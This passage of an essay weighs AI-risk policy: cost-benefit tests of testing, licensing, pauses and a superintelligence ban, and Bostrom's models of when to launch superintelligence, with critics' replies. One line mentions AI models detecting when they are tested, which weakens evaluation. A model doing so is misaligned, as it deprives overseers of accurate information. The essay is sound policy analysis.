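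Xi Jinping then visited Washington. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work.

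These talks count against the claim that the two rivals can't cooperate on AI at all. They are most useful if the countries face an assurance problem, because regular contact could help each side judge whether the other would hold back. If the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, talking won't be enough. Nothing announced so far would penalise a country for racing ahead, limit how fast either country develops AI, or let either inspect the other's laboratories.

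## Cheap precautions and costly ones

The United States and China would give up almost nothing by setting up an incident hotline, but they could give up a great deal in a pause. Everyday precautions vary just as widely. If wearing a seat belt lowers a driver's annual chance of death by 1 in 10,000, it is worth $1,000 a year at $10 million per statistical life, and buckling it takes less than an hour a year. Grounding every airliner would also save lives, but the average passenger would lose the trip to avoid a risk valued at 73 cents per boarding.

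The seat belt analogy therefore supports measures whose burden is small relative to the risk they remove. Anyone who uses it to argue for a ban on superintelligence also has to estimate how much people would give up under the ban and how much risk it would remove, since the analogy provides neither number.

### Testing and a moratorium

If an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, each percentage point of risk removed is worth 1 unit. A testing programme that costs 0.05 units and removes 0.2 percentage points of risk gains 0.2 units, so it passes the cost rule. A moratorium that costs 8 units and halves a 10 percent risk gains only 5 units, so it fails. It would pass if the risk started at 20 percent, because halving it would then gain 10 units.

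| Measure | Cost | Gain at a 10 percent risk | Gain at a 20 percent risk | Lowest risk at which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing (removes a fiftieth of the risk) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 percent |
| Moratorium (removes half of the risk) | 8 | 5 | 10 | 16 percent |

Someone who can't decide whether the risk is 5 or 20 percent can support the testing anyway, but not the moratorium.

Cheap measures can also weaken the case for costly ones. If safety research first cut a 20 percent risk to 12 percent, the moratorium would gain only 6 and would no longer be worth its cost.

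### Research, tests and incident reports

Safety research is the least controversial proposal. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Gowers advises. Gowers's figure of over eight million expected lives saved by a 0.1-point cut in the risk makes a strong case for cheap efforts like this one. At $10 million per statistical life, an institute that spends $10 million needs to save only one life on average to justify its cost, which means cutting the risk by about 1 in 8 billion. Even if Gowers's figure were a million times too high, the institute would still be well worth the money.

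However, almost any project could pass this test, because nobody can tell a project that cuts the risk by 1 in 8 billion from one that does nothing. The estimate is a reason to fund the field, but it doesn't help a donor choose between projects. Gowers adds that Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would do far more for safety than mathematicians can, especially in the short term.

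Testing costs a little more, since it can delay a release and requires companies to let outsiders in. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked for independent auditors in his September essay. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), analysts and former government evaluators say that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Tests that a company chooses for itself will probably cost it less, but they may also remove less risk.

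The best evidence for incident reporting comes from aviation. *Will there be warning shots?*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's If Anyone Builds It, describes how American regulators investigate every crash exhaustively and have kept fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. AI incidents are harder to learn from, because nobody can say with certainty why an AI system made a particular choice (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Other developers can still learn from an incident report what to watch for, even if they don't learn how to fix the problem.

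### Licences and pauses

Under a licensing system, developers would need permission before releasing a powerful model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed this in September 2026, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The main drawback would be delay, including for systems that turn out to be safe.

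Licensing works for drugs and aircraft partly because regulators know what to test. Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that it would work for superintelligence, because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such a system share human values. If they are right, a regulator would have to either approve systems it can't judge or approve none, which would amount to a ban.

A conditional pause goes further, but it can still be limited. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, American regulators grounded one type of airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX, for 20 months while Boeing fixed it, and passengers flew on other planes. Similarly, developers could stop building stronger models while people kept using the existing ones.

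*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a plan of this kind. In Gan's scenario, which starts from a forecast by the research group AI Futures Project, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control along the way. Under the plan, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then carries out the development it would have done anyway. Computing power quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

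The plan reduces the risk from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. By the cost rule, removing 67 percentage points of risk is worth 67 units, which is surely more than the lost services are worth. But 75 percent is far above what most surveyed researchers believe. If the plan cut a 10 percent risk in the same proportion, the reduction would be worth about 9 units.

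The result also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan's central guess is that a developer working only on safety could halve the danger every 2.9 months. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan guesses, no plan can keep the risk to about 1 percent a month without delaying AI by more than a year. Gan chose the one-year limit because a rival would need about that long to catch up.

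The cost of a pause is just as uncertain. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post, predicts that an international two-year pause starting in 2028 would at first cut spending on training by 90 percent, and that interest rates in 2029 would be about 7 percent instead of 11. These figures assume that without a pause, economic growth would climb to 30 percent a year by 2040. Other economists expect much slower growth. Wachter contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years with Amodei's expectation that it will compress decades of scientific progress into a few years.

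If Acemoglu is right, a two-year delay would lower output by roughly 0.1 percent. If the economy is growing by 30 percent a year, the same delay would lower it by about 40 percent. A pause could therefore be hundreds of times more expensive in one case than in the other. *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a forum post from September 2026, reports not having found a great analysis of the question. The cost of a pause probably rises with the danger, though, because an AI that barely affects the economy is unlikely to take control of the world.

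### A ban that could last for decades

The most expensive proposal is the global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Support for banning superintelligence has spread beyond them. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom, and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

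Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Inspectors would monitor every large collection of AI chips, and countries that broke the rules could face sanctions or stronger action. People could keep using existing models.

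The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They propose it anyway because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a prohibited model with a hundredth of the computation and would no longer need anyone's approval.

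Nobody has tried a ban like this on AI, so the evidence that it would work comes from partial precedents such as nuclear inspections. Scher and colleagues think that it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but that progress in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledge that it would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, giving up America's lead and creating some openings for authoritarian governments.

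Scher and colleagues nevertheless think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is enough to justify the ban. The cost rule doesn't support that conclusion without an estimate of the ban's total cost, which they don't give. Eliminating a 10 percent risk is worth 10 units, so the ban passes only if it costs less than that. They also accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. If it removed 6 of the 10 percentage points, the remaining decades of the ban could remove at most 4, so they would have to cost less than 4 units.

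Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so for them almost any sacrifice is worth making to prevent it. The argument from 10 percent is for people who don't share that belief, and for them the size of the sacrifice matters a great deal.

One way to avoid estimating costs is to adopt a precautionary principle, which forbids any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The philosopher Vredenburgh objects that the result depends on whether one judges each step separately or the whole series together. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of extinction, and companies release 50 models that each add 0.2 points of risk. Each release is acceptable by itself, but together they add 10 points, which is well over the limit. The cost rule largely avoids this problem because the 50 small expected losses add up to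 a large one.

### Agreeing to one thing and getting another

Critics charge that people who campaign about AI risk win agreement to precautions that demand little and then ask for ones that demand much more. Almost everyone approves of seat belts and fire insurance, and it is hard to object to more safety research. A reader who has agreed to all this may then be told that the same reasoning justifies an international ban.

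Support for modest precautions is sometimes counted as support for much more demanding ones. Scher and colleagues cite the 2023 statement on extinction as evidence of a broad consensus that the danger needs attention, but one signatory, Sam Altman, runs a company that their proposed agreement would stop from training stronger models. Sanders and Casar's bill combines federal licences with a temporary pause and a permanent prohibition of superintelligence, so a legislator who wants only the licences has to vote for all three. Analogies make this shift harder to notice. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize complains that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables without stating their premises clearly, and a parable seldom includes the drawbacks of the policy it is meant to support.

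But the charge is about how people argue, and a costly measure can still be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues answer the question "Wouldn't a less costly plan work?" and argue for the halt separately from the claim that the danger is real.

At a 10 percent risk, some very expensive measures are worth their cost. At $10 million per statistical life, halving that risk is worth $500,000 to each person, or nearly six years of American GDP per head. The moratorium that failed the cost-benefit test earlier would cost $800,000 per person on this scale. In Charles Jones's baseline model, spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year is also justified at this level of risk, with all ten years of costs counted.

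These sums leave out people who would die while waiting for cures that AI might have provided.

### What waiting is worth

Another reply is that waiting has a value of its own when the possible loss is irreversible. Suppose superintelligence would bring benefits worth 12 units, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, and the risk of catastrophe is either 2 percent or 18 percent, with even odds. The average risk is 10 percent, so building it now looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 12 − 10 = 2.

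Now suppose that waiting a year loses 1 unit of value, and that researchers learn the true risk during that year. If it is 2 percent, people build superintelligence and gain 10. If it is 18 percent, they don't, and gain nothing. The average is 5, or 4 after subtracting the loss from waiting, which is twice as good as going ahead immediately. Economists use the term "option value" for the advantage of keeping a choice open. Waiting has option value here because people can still build superintelligence later, but they can't reverse extinction.

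Waiting is valuable only if people learn something. In this example, building at once is better if the year's research has less than a one-in-three chance of settling the question.

Option value can also justify preparing for a moratorium that isn't yet worth its cost. Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that the risk is 20 percent, and that otherwise it is about 7 percent, which again averages about 10 percent. The moratorium from the earlier example isn't worth its cost today. But if evidence later showed that the risk was 20 percent, the moratorium would gain 10 units at a cost of 8, for a net gain of 2. Since the chance of this is 1 in 4, being able to impose the moratorium is worth 0.5 units, so a system for tracking AI chips that costs 0.3 is worth building now.

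This assumes that the evidence will arrive while a moratorium would still work. Scher and colleagues think governments can't count on that, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones. Meanwhile, chips spread and countries may build secret data centres.

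Yudkowsky and Soares advise against starting with steps that only keep a shutdown possible. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), they write that the situation is already out of hand and may not get much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues also want a full ban, but they describe a staged route that begins with cheaper measures because governments are not yet willing to go further. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent has good reason to adopt those early measures even if it never intends to accept a full ban.

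### When precautions backfire

The cost rule so far has assumed that precautions reduce risk, but some may increase it. Gan distinguishes the danger of developing a stronger system from the danger of continuing to operate the current one, and a pause in development prevents only the first. If operating today's models added 0.1 percentage points of risk a month, it would add 2.4 points over a two-year pause. The pause would make people safer only if it reduced later risks by more than that.

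Computing power would also accumulate during a pause. If it quadruples in a year, and research speed rises with its square root, a developer that resumed its usual work afterwards would advance twice as fast as before. Gan's plan avoids this by holding the developer to the original schedule.

Safety research can also speed up AI development. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and Its Discontents*, note that training models on human feedback, a standard safety technique, arguably made them reliable enough to sell.

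Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical argument in *AI Safety*, whose subtitle is *A Climb to Armageddon?* They generalise from the doomed rock climber and her chalk:

1. AI will sooner or later fail disastrously, for example by killing 10,000 people or more.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
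4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So they shouldn't adopt such safety measures.

The argument doesn't apply to most everyday precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider the reply that safety may improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which destruction does not. Even if safety is usually ahead, one lapse at the wrong moment is enough to cause disaster. Another reply is that we may be able to limit the damage when AI fails. They think this faces the same obstacles, and it could not reverse any deaths.

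The third reply is that people should look beyond the first failure, partly because they may learn from it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne respond that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. This is their least convincing answer, because an early, minor failure is useful only if it changes what people do next.

Suppose a catastrophe costs 100 and a minor accident costs 1. Without safety work the accident happens. With probability *b* it persuades people to stop, and otherwise they carry on until the catastrophe. Safety work prevents the accident, and also prevents the catastrophe with probability *s*. The expected losses are

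Without safety work: 1 + (1 − *b*) × 100

With safety work: (1 − *s*) × 100

Safety work is better whenever *s* is greater than *b* − 0.01, so it is worth doing if it is at least as likely to prevent the catastrophe as a minor accident is to make people stop. The first premise of the Armageddon argument in effect assumes that safety work has no chance of preventing the catastrophe (*s* = 0).

There are reasons to think *b* is low. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines possible AI disasters, including pandemics and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be no accident that prompts an adequate response. Sterri and Skjelbred add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a huge one might come too late.

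Relying on accidents is also morally dubious. Vredenburgh argues that a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident treats the victims as a mere means. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who have proposed using accidents to win support for a ban, reply that they want campaigners to be ready when an accident happens, and don't want anybody to cause or allow one. Being ready is a sensible precaution, and it gives nobody a reason to stop preventing accidents.

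A reader of the forum post about *AI Safety* objected that the main measure campaigners want is a halt, which the Armageddon argument doesn't count against. The argument may even support a halt, and Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence. If a climber is certain to fall and chalk will only let her climb higher first, the obvious response is to persuade her to come down.

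## When taking a serious risk is the prudent choice

A climber who turns back is soon out of danger, but for people with no safe option, taking a serious risk can be the prudent choice. Eighteenth-century Europeans argued about such a choice when smallpox was killing many of their children and the only way to protect a child was to infect the child on purpose.

### Smallpox inoculation

Before Edward Jenner introduced a much safer vaccine in 1796, doctors inoculated people against smallpox by putting matter from a smallpox sore into a cut in the skin. Patients usually had a mild case and were then immune for life, but about 1 in 200 died. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli presented the Paris Academy of Sciences with a calculation of whether the risk was worth taking.

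Daniel Bernoulli assumed that smallpox each year infects 1 in 8 of the people who haven't yet had it, and kills 1 in 8 of those it infects. From a table of deaths at each age, he worked out that a newborn could expect to live 26 years and 7 months. Without smallpox, the figure would be 29 years and 9 months. A 1 in 200 risk of dying from inoculation would reduce that gain by less than two months, so inoculating everyone at birth would add about three years to the average life.

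The same figures give the highest risk worth taking. If inoculation kills with probability *x*, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 29.75 > 26.58

or when *x* is below 10.6 percent. By this measure, parents should accept a procedure that kills one baby in ten, which is about the risk on the plane that nobody would board.

Jean le Rond d'Alembert, another mathematician, supported inoculation but objected to Bernoulli's calculation. He argued that a state may reasonably care about the average length of its citizens' lives, but an individual has only one life to lose. Someone who was inoculated could die within weeks, while without inoculation they might not catch smallpox for decades, and many of the years gained come at the end of life. He thought a person could reasonably give more weight to the present danger. He also doubted Bernoulli's two figures of 1 in 8, because nobody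 had good records of smallpox at each age.

D'Alembert's objection isn't very strong when the risk of dying from inoculation is 1 in 200, as it actually was. On Bernoulli's assumptions, an unprotected child has a 1 in 64 chance of dying from smallpox every year, and so runs the same risk about every four months. Benjamin Franklin lost a four-year-old son to smallpox in 1736 and wrote that he bitterly regretted not having had him inoculated. But if inoculation carried a 10 percent risk of death, a parent could refuse it without making a mistake in arithmetic. Using average life expectancy to decide is fairly uncontroversial when the immediate risk is small, but much more controversial when it is large.

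Inoculation also put other people at risk, because inoculated patients could infect them. In 1763 the Parlement of Paris banned the practice inside the city after an outbreak.

### Heart surgery instead of Russian roulette

In February 2026 Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligence. He thinks a better comparison than Russian roulette is a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health.

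In this analogy, humanity's illness is ordinary death. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in the title of their book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will otherwise die, most of them within a few decades. He hopes superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing.

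He calculates from a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective would also count people who might live later, and he leaves that for future work.

### The go or no-go condition

The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. (Global life expectancy at birth is about 73, and the median person is a little over 30.) He supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

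If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below 97.1 percent. If superintelligence would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent. This is Bernoulli's condition with different numbers.

| Choice | Years left if refused | Years left if it succeeds | Highest risk that raises life expectancy |
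|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation at birth | 26.6 | 29.75 | 10.6% |
| Superintelligence that adds 2 years | 40 | 42 | 4.8% |
| Superintelligence that adds 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33.3% |
| Superintelligence that ends ageing | 40 | 1,400 | 97.1% |

The quality of life matters as well as its length. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, the limit on acceptable risk for an extra 20 years would be 66.7 percent.

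The model assumes that superintelligence would end ageing. Nobody knows whether it would, but doubting it lowers the highest acceptable risk less than one might expect. Suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that a successful launch leads to 1,400-year lives, and that otherwise people get their usual 40 years. That small chance raises the average value of a successful launch to 53.6 years, so the highest acceptable risk is still 25 percent.

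Few people would stake their lives on that chance, because a 1,400-year life doesn't seem 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. Bostrom accepts that many people value extra years less the more they already have, and that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. If the value of extra years declines at the rate he takes from health economics, the 25 percent falls to about 11 percent.

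### 170,000 deaths a day

Most people who want to slow AI down don't want to give it up forever, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom counts these deaths as part of the harm of delay.

Fewer people would die because of a delay if superintelligence couldn't save most of those who die each year. New treatments need trials, factories and doctors, and some deaths aren't caused by disease. But suppose a one-year delay in the launch would postpone the end of nearly all deaths by a year. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it loses if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points.

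Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how large the risk is and how quickly safety research reduces it. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, a year's delay lowers a 20 percent risk by 2 percentage points but a 5 percent risk by only half a point. If the harm from the delay is equivalent to a risk between those two amounts, waiting makes sense at 20 percent but not at 5.

### How long to wait

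Bostrom's timing model makes the same comparison continuously. People die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a rate *r*, which is about 0.105 if it falls by 10 percent a year. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has dropped to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk starts above *p*\*, the best delay is ln(*p*₀/*p*\*)/*r* years. If it starts below, the model recommends launching immediately.

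| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1 percent | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10 percent | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. Take an initial risk of 50 percent. If progress is 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by only half a point. Meanwhile 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have lived on after an immediate launch, so the delay does more harm than good. If progress is 90 percent a year, waiting is well worth it, but the risk is so low after two years that there is little left to wait for. The longest delays come from a high risk and slow but steady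 progress. At a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress, the formula gives 31 years. (Bostrom's published table has 14.3 years there, apparently by mistake.)

The model overstates how many people die while the world waits. It turns an average of 40 remaining years into a 2.5 percent chance of death every year, but most people with 40 years left are much less likely than that to die next year. At 2.5 percent a year, about 550,000 of the world's eight billion people would die each day, over three times the real number.

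With the real death rate of about 0.8 percent, and risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6 percent, compared with 19 percent before. If we allow for the ageing of today's population, the best delay from a starting risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to roughly ten years. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should wait about four years instead of launching at once, but someone who puts it at 5 percent still has no reason to wait.

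Bostrom's refinements also change the answer. He adds a 3 percent discount rate, so that later years count for less, then assumes that life after a launch is twice as good, and then that people value each extra year less than the one before.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | 20 percent risk, falling by 10 percent a year | 50 percent risk, falling by 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | No delay |
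| Later years count for less | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No delay | No delay |
| Extra years lose value | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that long delays are best only when the risk is very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, which fairly describes his tables. But the model's answer can go from zero to 29 years and back to zero as its assumptions change, so it is better for seeing which assumptions matter than for choosing a date. Bostrom also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

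### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Real safety research won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system that could become superintelligent, because they can then study that system and use it to help with research. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until the system arrives. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for about four months and 25 percent for the next year, before slowing again.

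If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once the system exists. If developers could somehow skip the five years of waiting, it would be even better to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. At the rates he assumes, the risk at launch would be about 10 percent, only slightly more than the 9 percent on the slower schedule, and the benefits would come four and a half years sooner. He uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to sum up his advice to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it.

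This advice depends on the burst of progress, which is a guess. It also assumes that a rushed project would benefit as much from the final months as a careful one, and that developers would pause when the time came. The better a model can detect tests, the less developers learn from studying it.

Testing doesn't make the recommended risks small, either. In another version of the model, the system is available now, and its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Developers test it periodically and launch only when the results look good enough. Under the best policy, they wait five years on average and launch at an average risk of 20.6 percent.

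The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours speed. If a life is more or less complete at 70, the extra weight favours delay instead, because the young have much to lose from an early launch and the old have little to gain. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at that age. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently still valued their time.

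### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom warns that an attempt to pause AI development could leave the world worse off, even if a well-timed pause would be good. If governments pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, they may refuse to pause later, when it would matter more. A pause that exempts national security would move AI research into the military, where outsiders see less of it. Research could also move to countries that care less about safety. The systems used to enforce a global ban might be turned to oppression, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

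He is less worried about a leading developer that uses up its lead on extra precautions. That requires no new authority, and it ends when a rival catches up. But he doesn't think it would gain much time, since the leaders are only months apart. He also sees a possible role for a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors to verify compliance.

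He gives no estimate of how likely any of these possibilities is. Some also count against rushing, since a race to build superintelligence could equally draw in the military or concentrate power in a few hands. The list is most useful for telling a better pause from a worse one. He acknowledges that even a failed campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety.

### Longer lives and larger incomes

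The high limits on acceptable risk in Bostrom's model come from longer lives. In Charles Jones's 2024 model, the main benefit is money, and the limits are often far lower. In this model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, and society decides when to switch it off for good.

At the start, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Running AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss of 1 percent of six, or 0.06, and a gain of 0.10, so it is worth the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

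How long society should run AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar, society should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 percent richer and would have faced a 4 percent chance of extinction.

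Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers mortality, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. Under Bostrom's condition, halving the death rate would justify a 50 percent risk even if incomes didn't rise. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to extend their lives much should therefore be far more cautious than the surgery analogy suggests.

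### The patient and the species

The disease in the surgery analogy is certain to kill the patient. Ordinary mortality is also certain to kill everyone now alive, but it doesn't threaten humanity's survival, because new generations are born.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models how the risk of one's own death and the risk of human extinction affect people's patience. In the model, people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but nothing makes up for extinction.

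A simpler model, which Binder published in 2021, shows how much depends on this. It aims only to maximise the chance that humanity survives and builds safe superintelligence. While people wait, they face a background risk of extinction from other causes, λ. They should launch once the risk from AI has fallen to

λ / (λ + *r*)

If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety research cuts the AI risk by 10 percent a year, launching now is better than waiting only once the AI risk falls below 0.9 percent. Replacing the background risk with an individual's 2.5 percent annual chance of death raises that limit to 19 percent, almost exactly Bostrom's figure. If the AI risk starts at 5 percent, someone who wants to live as long as possible should therefore launch today, but someone who wants humanity to survive should wait about 16 years.

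The surgery analogy also has trouble with the questions that people ask about the plane:

- **Consent.** The patient can refuse the operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch.
- **Number of lives.** If the surgery fails, one person dies, and the patient's family and everyone else carry on. A failed launch could kill everyone at once.
- **Evidence.** Surgeons know roughly how many bypass patients die and how long the others live. Both the danger of superintelligence and its promised cure are matters of opinion.
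- **Other treatments.** A heart patient may have the option of drugs. Medicine could also slow ageing without superintelligence, in which case Bostrom agrees that waiting much longer could be best. But he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

The operation could also leave people worse off than dead. Bostrom's model counts only extinction as a disaster, and he notes that some people might survive a launch that went wrong. But survivors who had permanently lost control of their future might not be glad to be alive.

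The analogy is still better than the plane in one important respect, because it draws attention to what happens to people who refuse the risk. Unlike someone who stays off a dangerous plane, an 85-year-old or a person with incurable cancer is still in danger after refusing.

### Häggström's criticism

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for rushing abhorrent. He is dismayed that Bostrom leaves out the vast number of people who might live in the future, which his earlier work emphasised. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be worthwhile, from an impersonal perspective, if they made extinction less likely.

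Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Noetel's survey of Australians partly supports him. Half of them refused a 1 percent risk of catastrophe for a reward that included 20 more years of life, and half accepted it. Bostrom's condition allows a risk of up to 33 percent for those 20 years alone.

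Häggström would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that the paper doesn't mention consent. Bostrom told a reader with a similar complaint that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the odds, which doesn't depend on who ought to decide. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but not of treating the calculation as permission to build superintelligence.

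### The debate on LessWrong

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several of the same points. One wrote that people want their children to be happy, the world to carry on and life to remain understandable, and that the model leaves these wishes out. Bostrom replied that he had discussed concern for relatives, which has opposing effects because people want more time for their children but also want their parents to live to see the cures. He agreed that not wanting the world to end matters and said it belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

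Another reader called it sociopathic to base public decisions on a view that ignores future people. He argued that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tenuous chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived, and often leave them heavy debts.

His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Suppose everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, even though nobody alive would die any sooner. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the person-affecting calculation alone. A third reader cited a survey in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad, so the public may care less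 about the distant future than the critic thinks.

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the go or no-go condition permits killing 96 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 4 percent can live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. Yet a 96 percent chance that everybody dies is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to continue the species.

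Bostrom compares the person-affecting view to one party in a "moral parliament", whose interests deserve a hearing alongside others, and doesn't claim that the view is correct. He also states in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration anyway, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

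If the other parties in that parliament have even a modest say, the recommended delay changes a good deal. In the basic model with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best choice for people who think only of themselves is to wait eight months and launch at a risk of 19 percent. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, which would still leave them about 1,000 years, they could wait nearly 11 years and launch at a risk of 6 percent.
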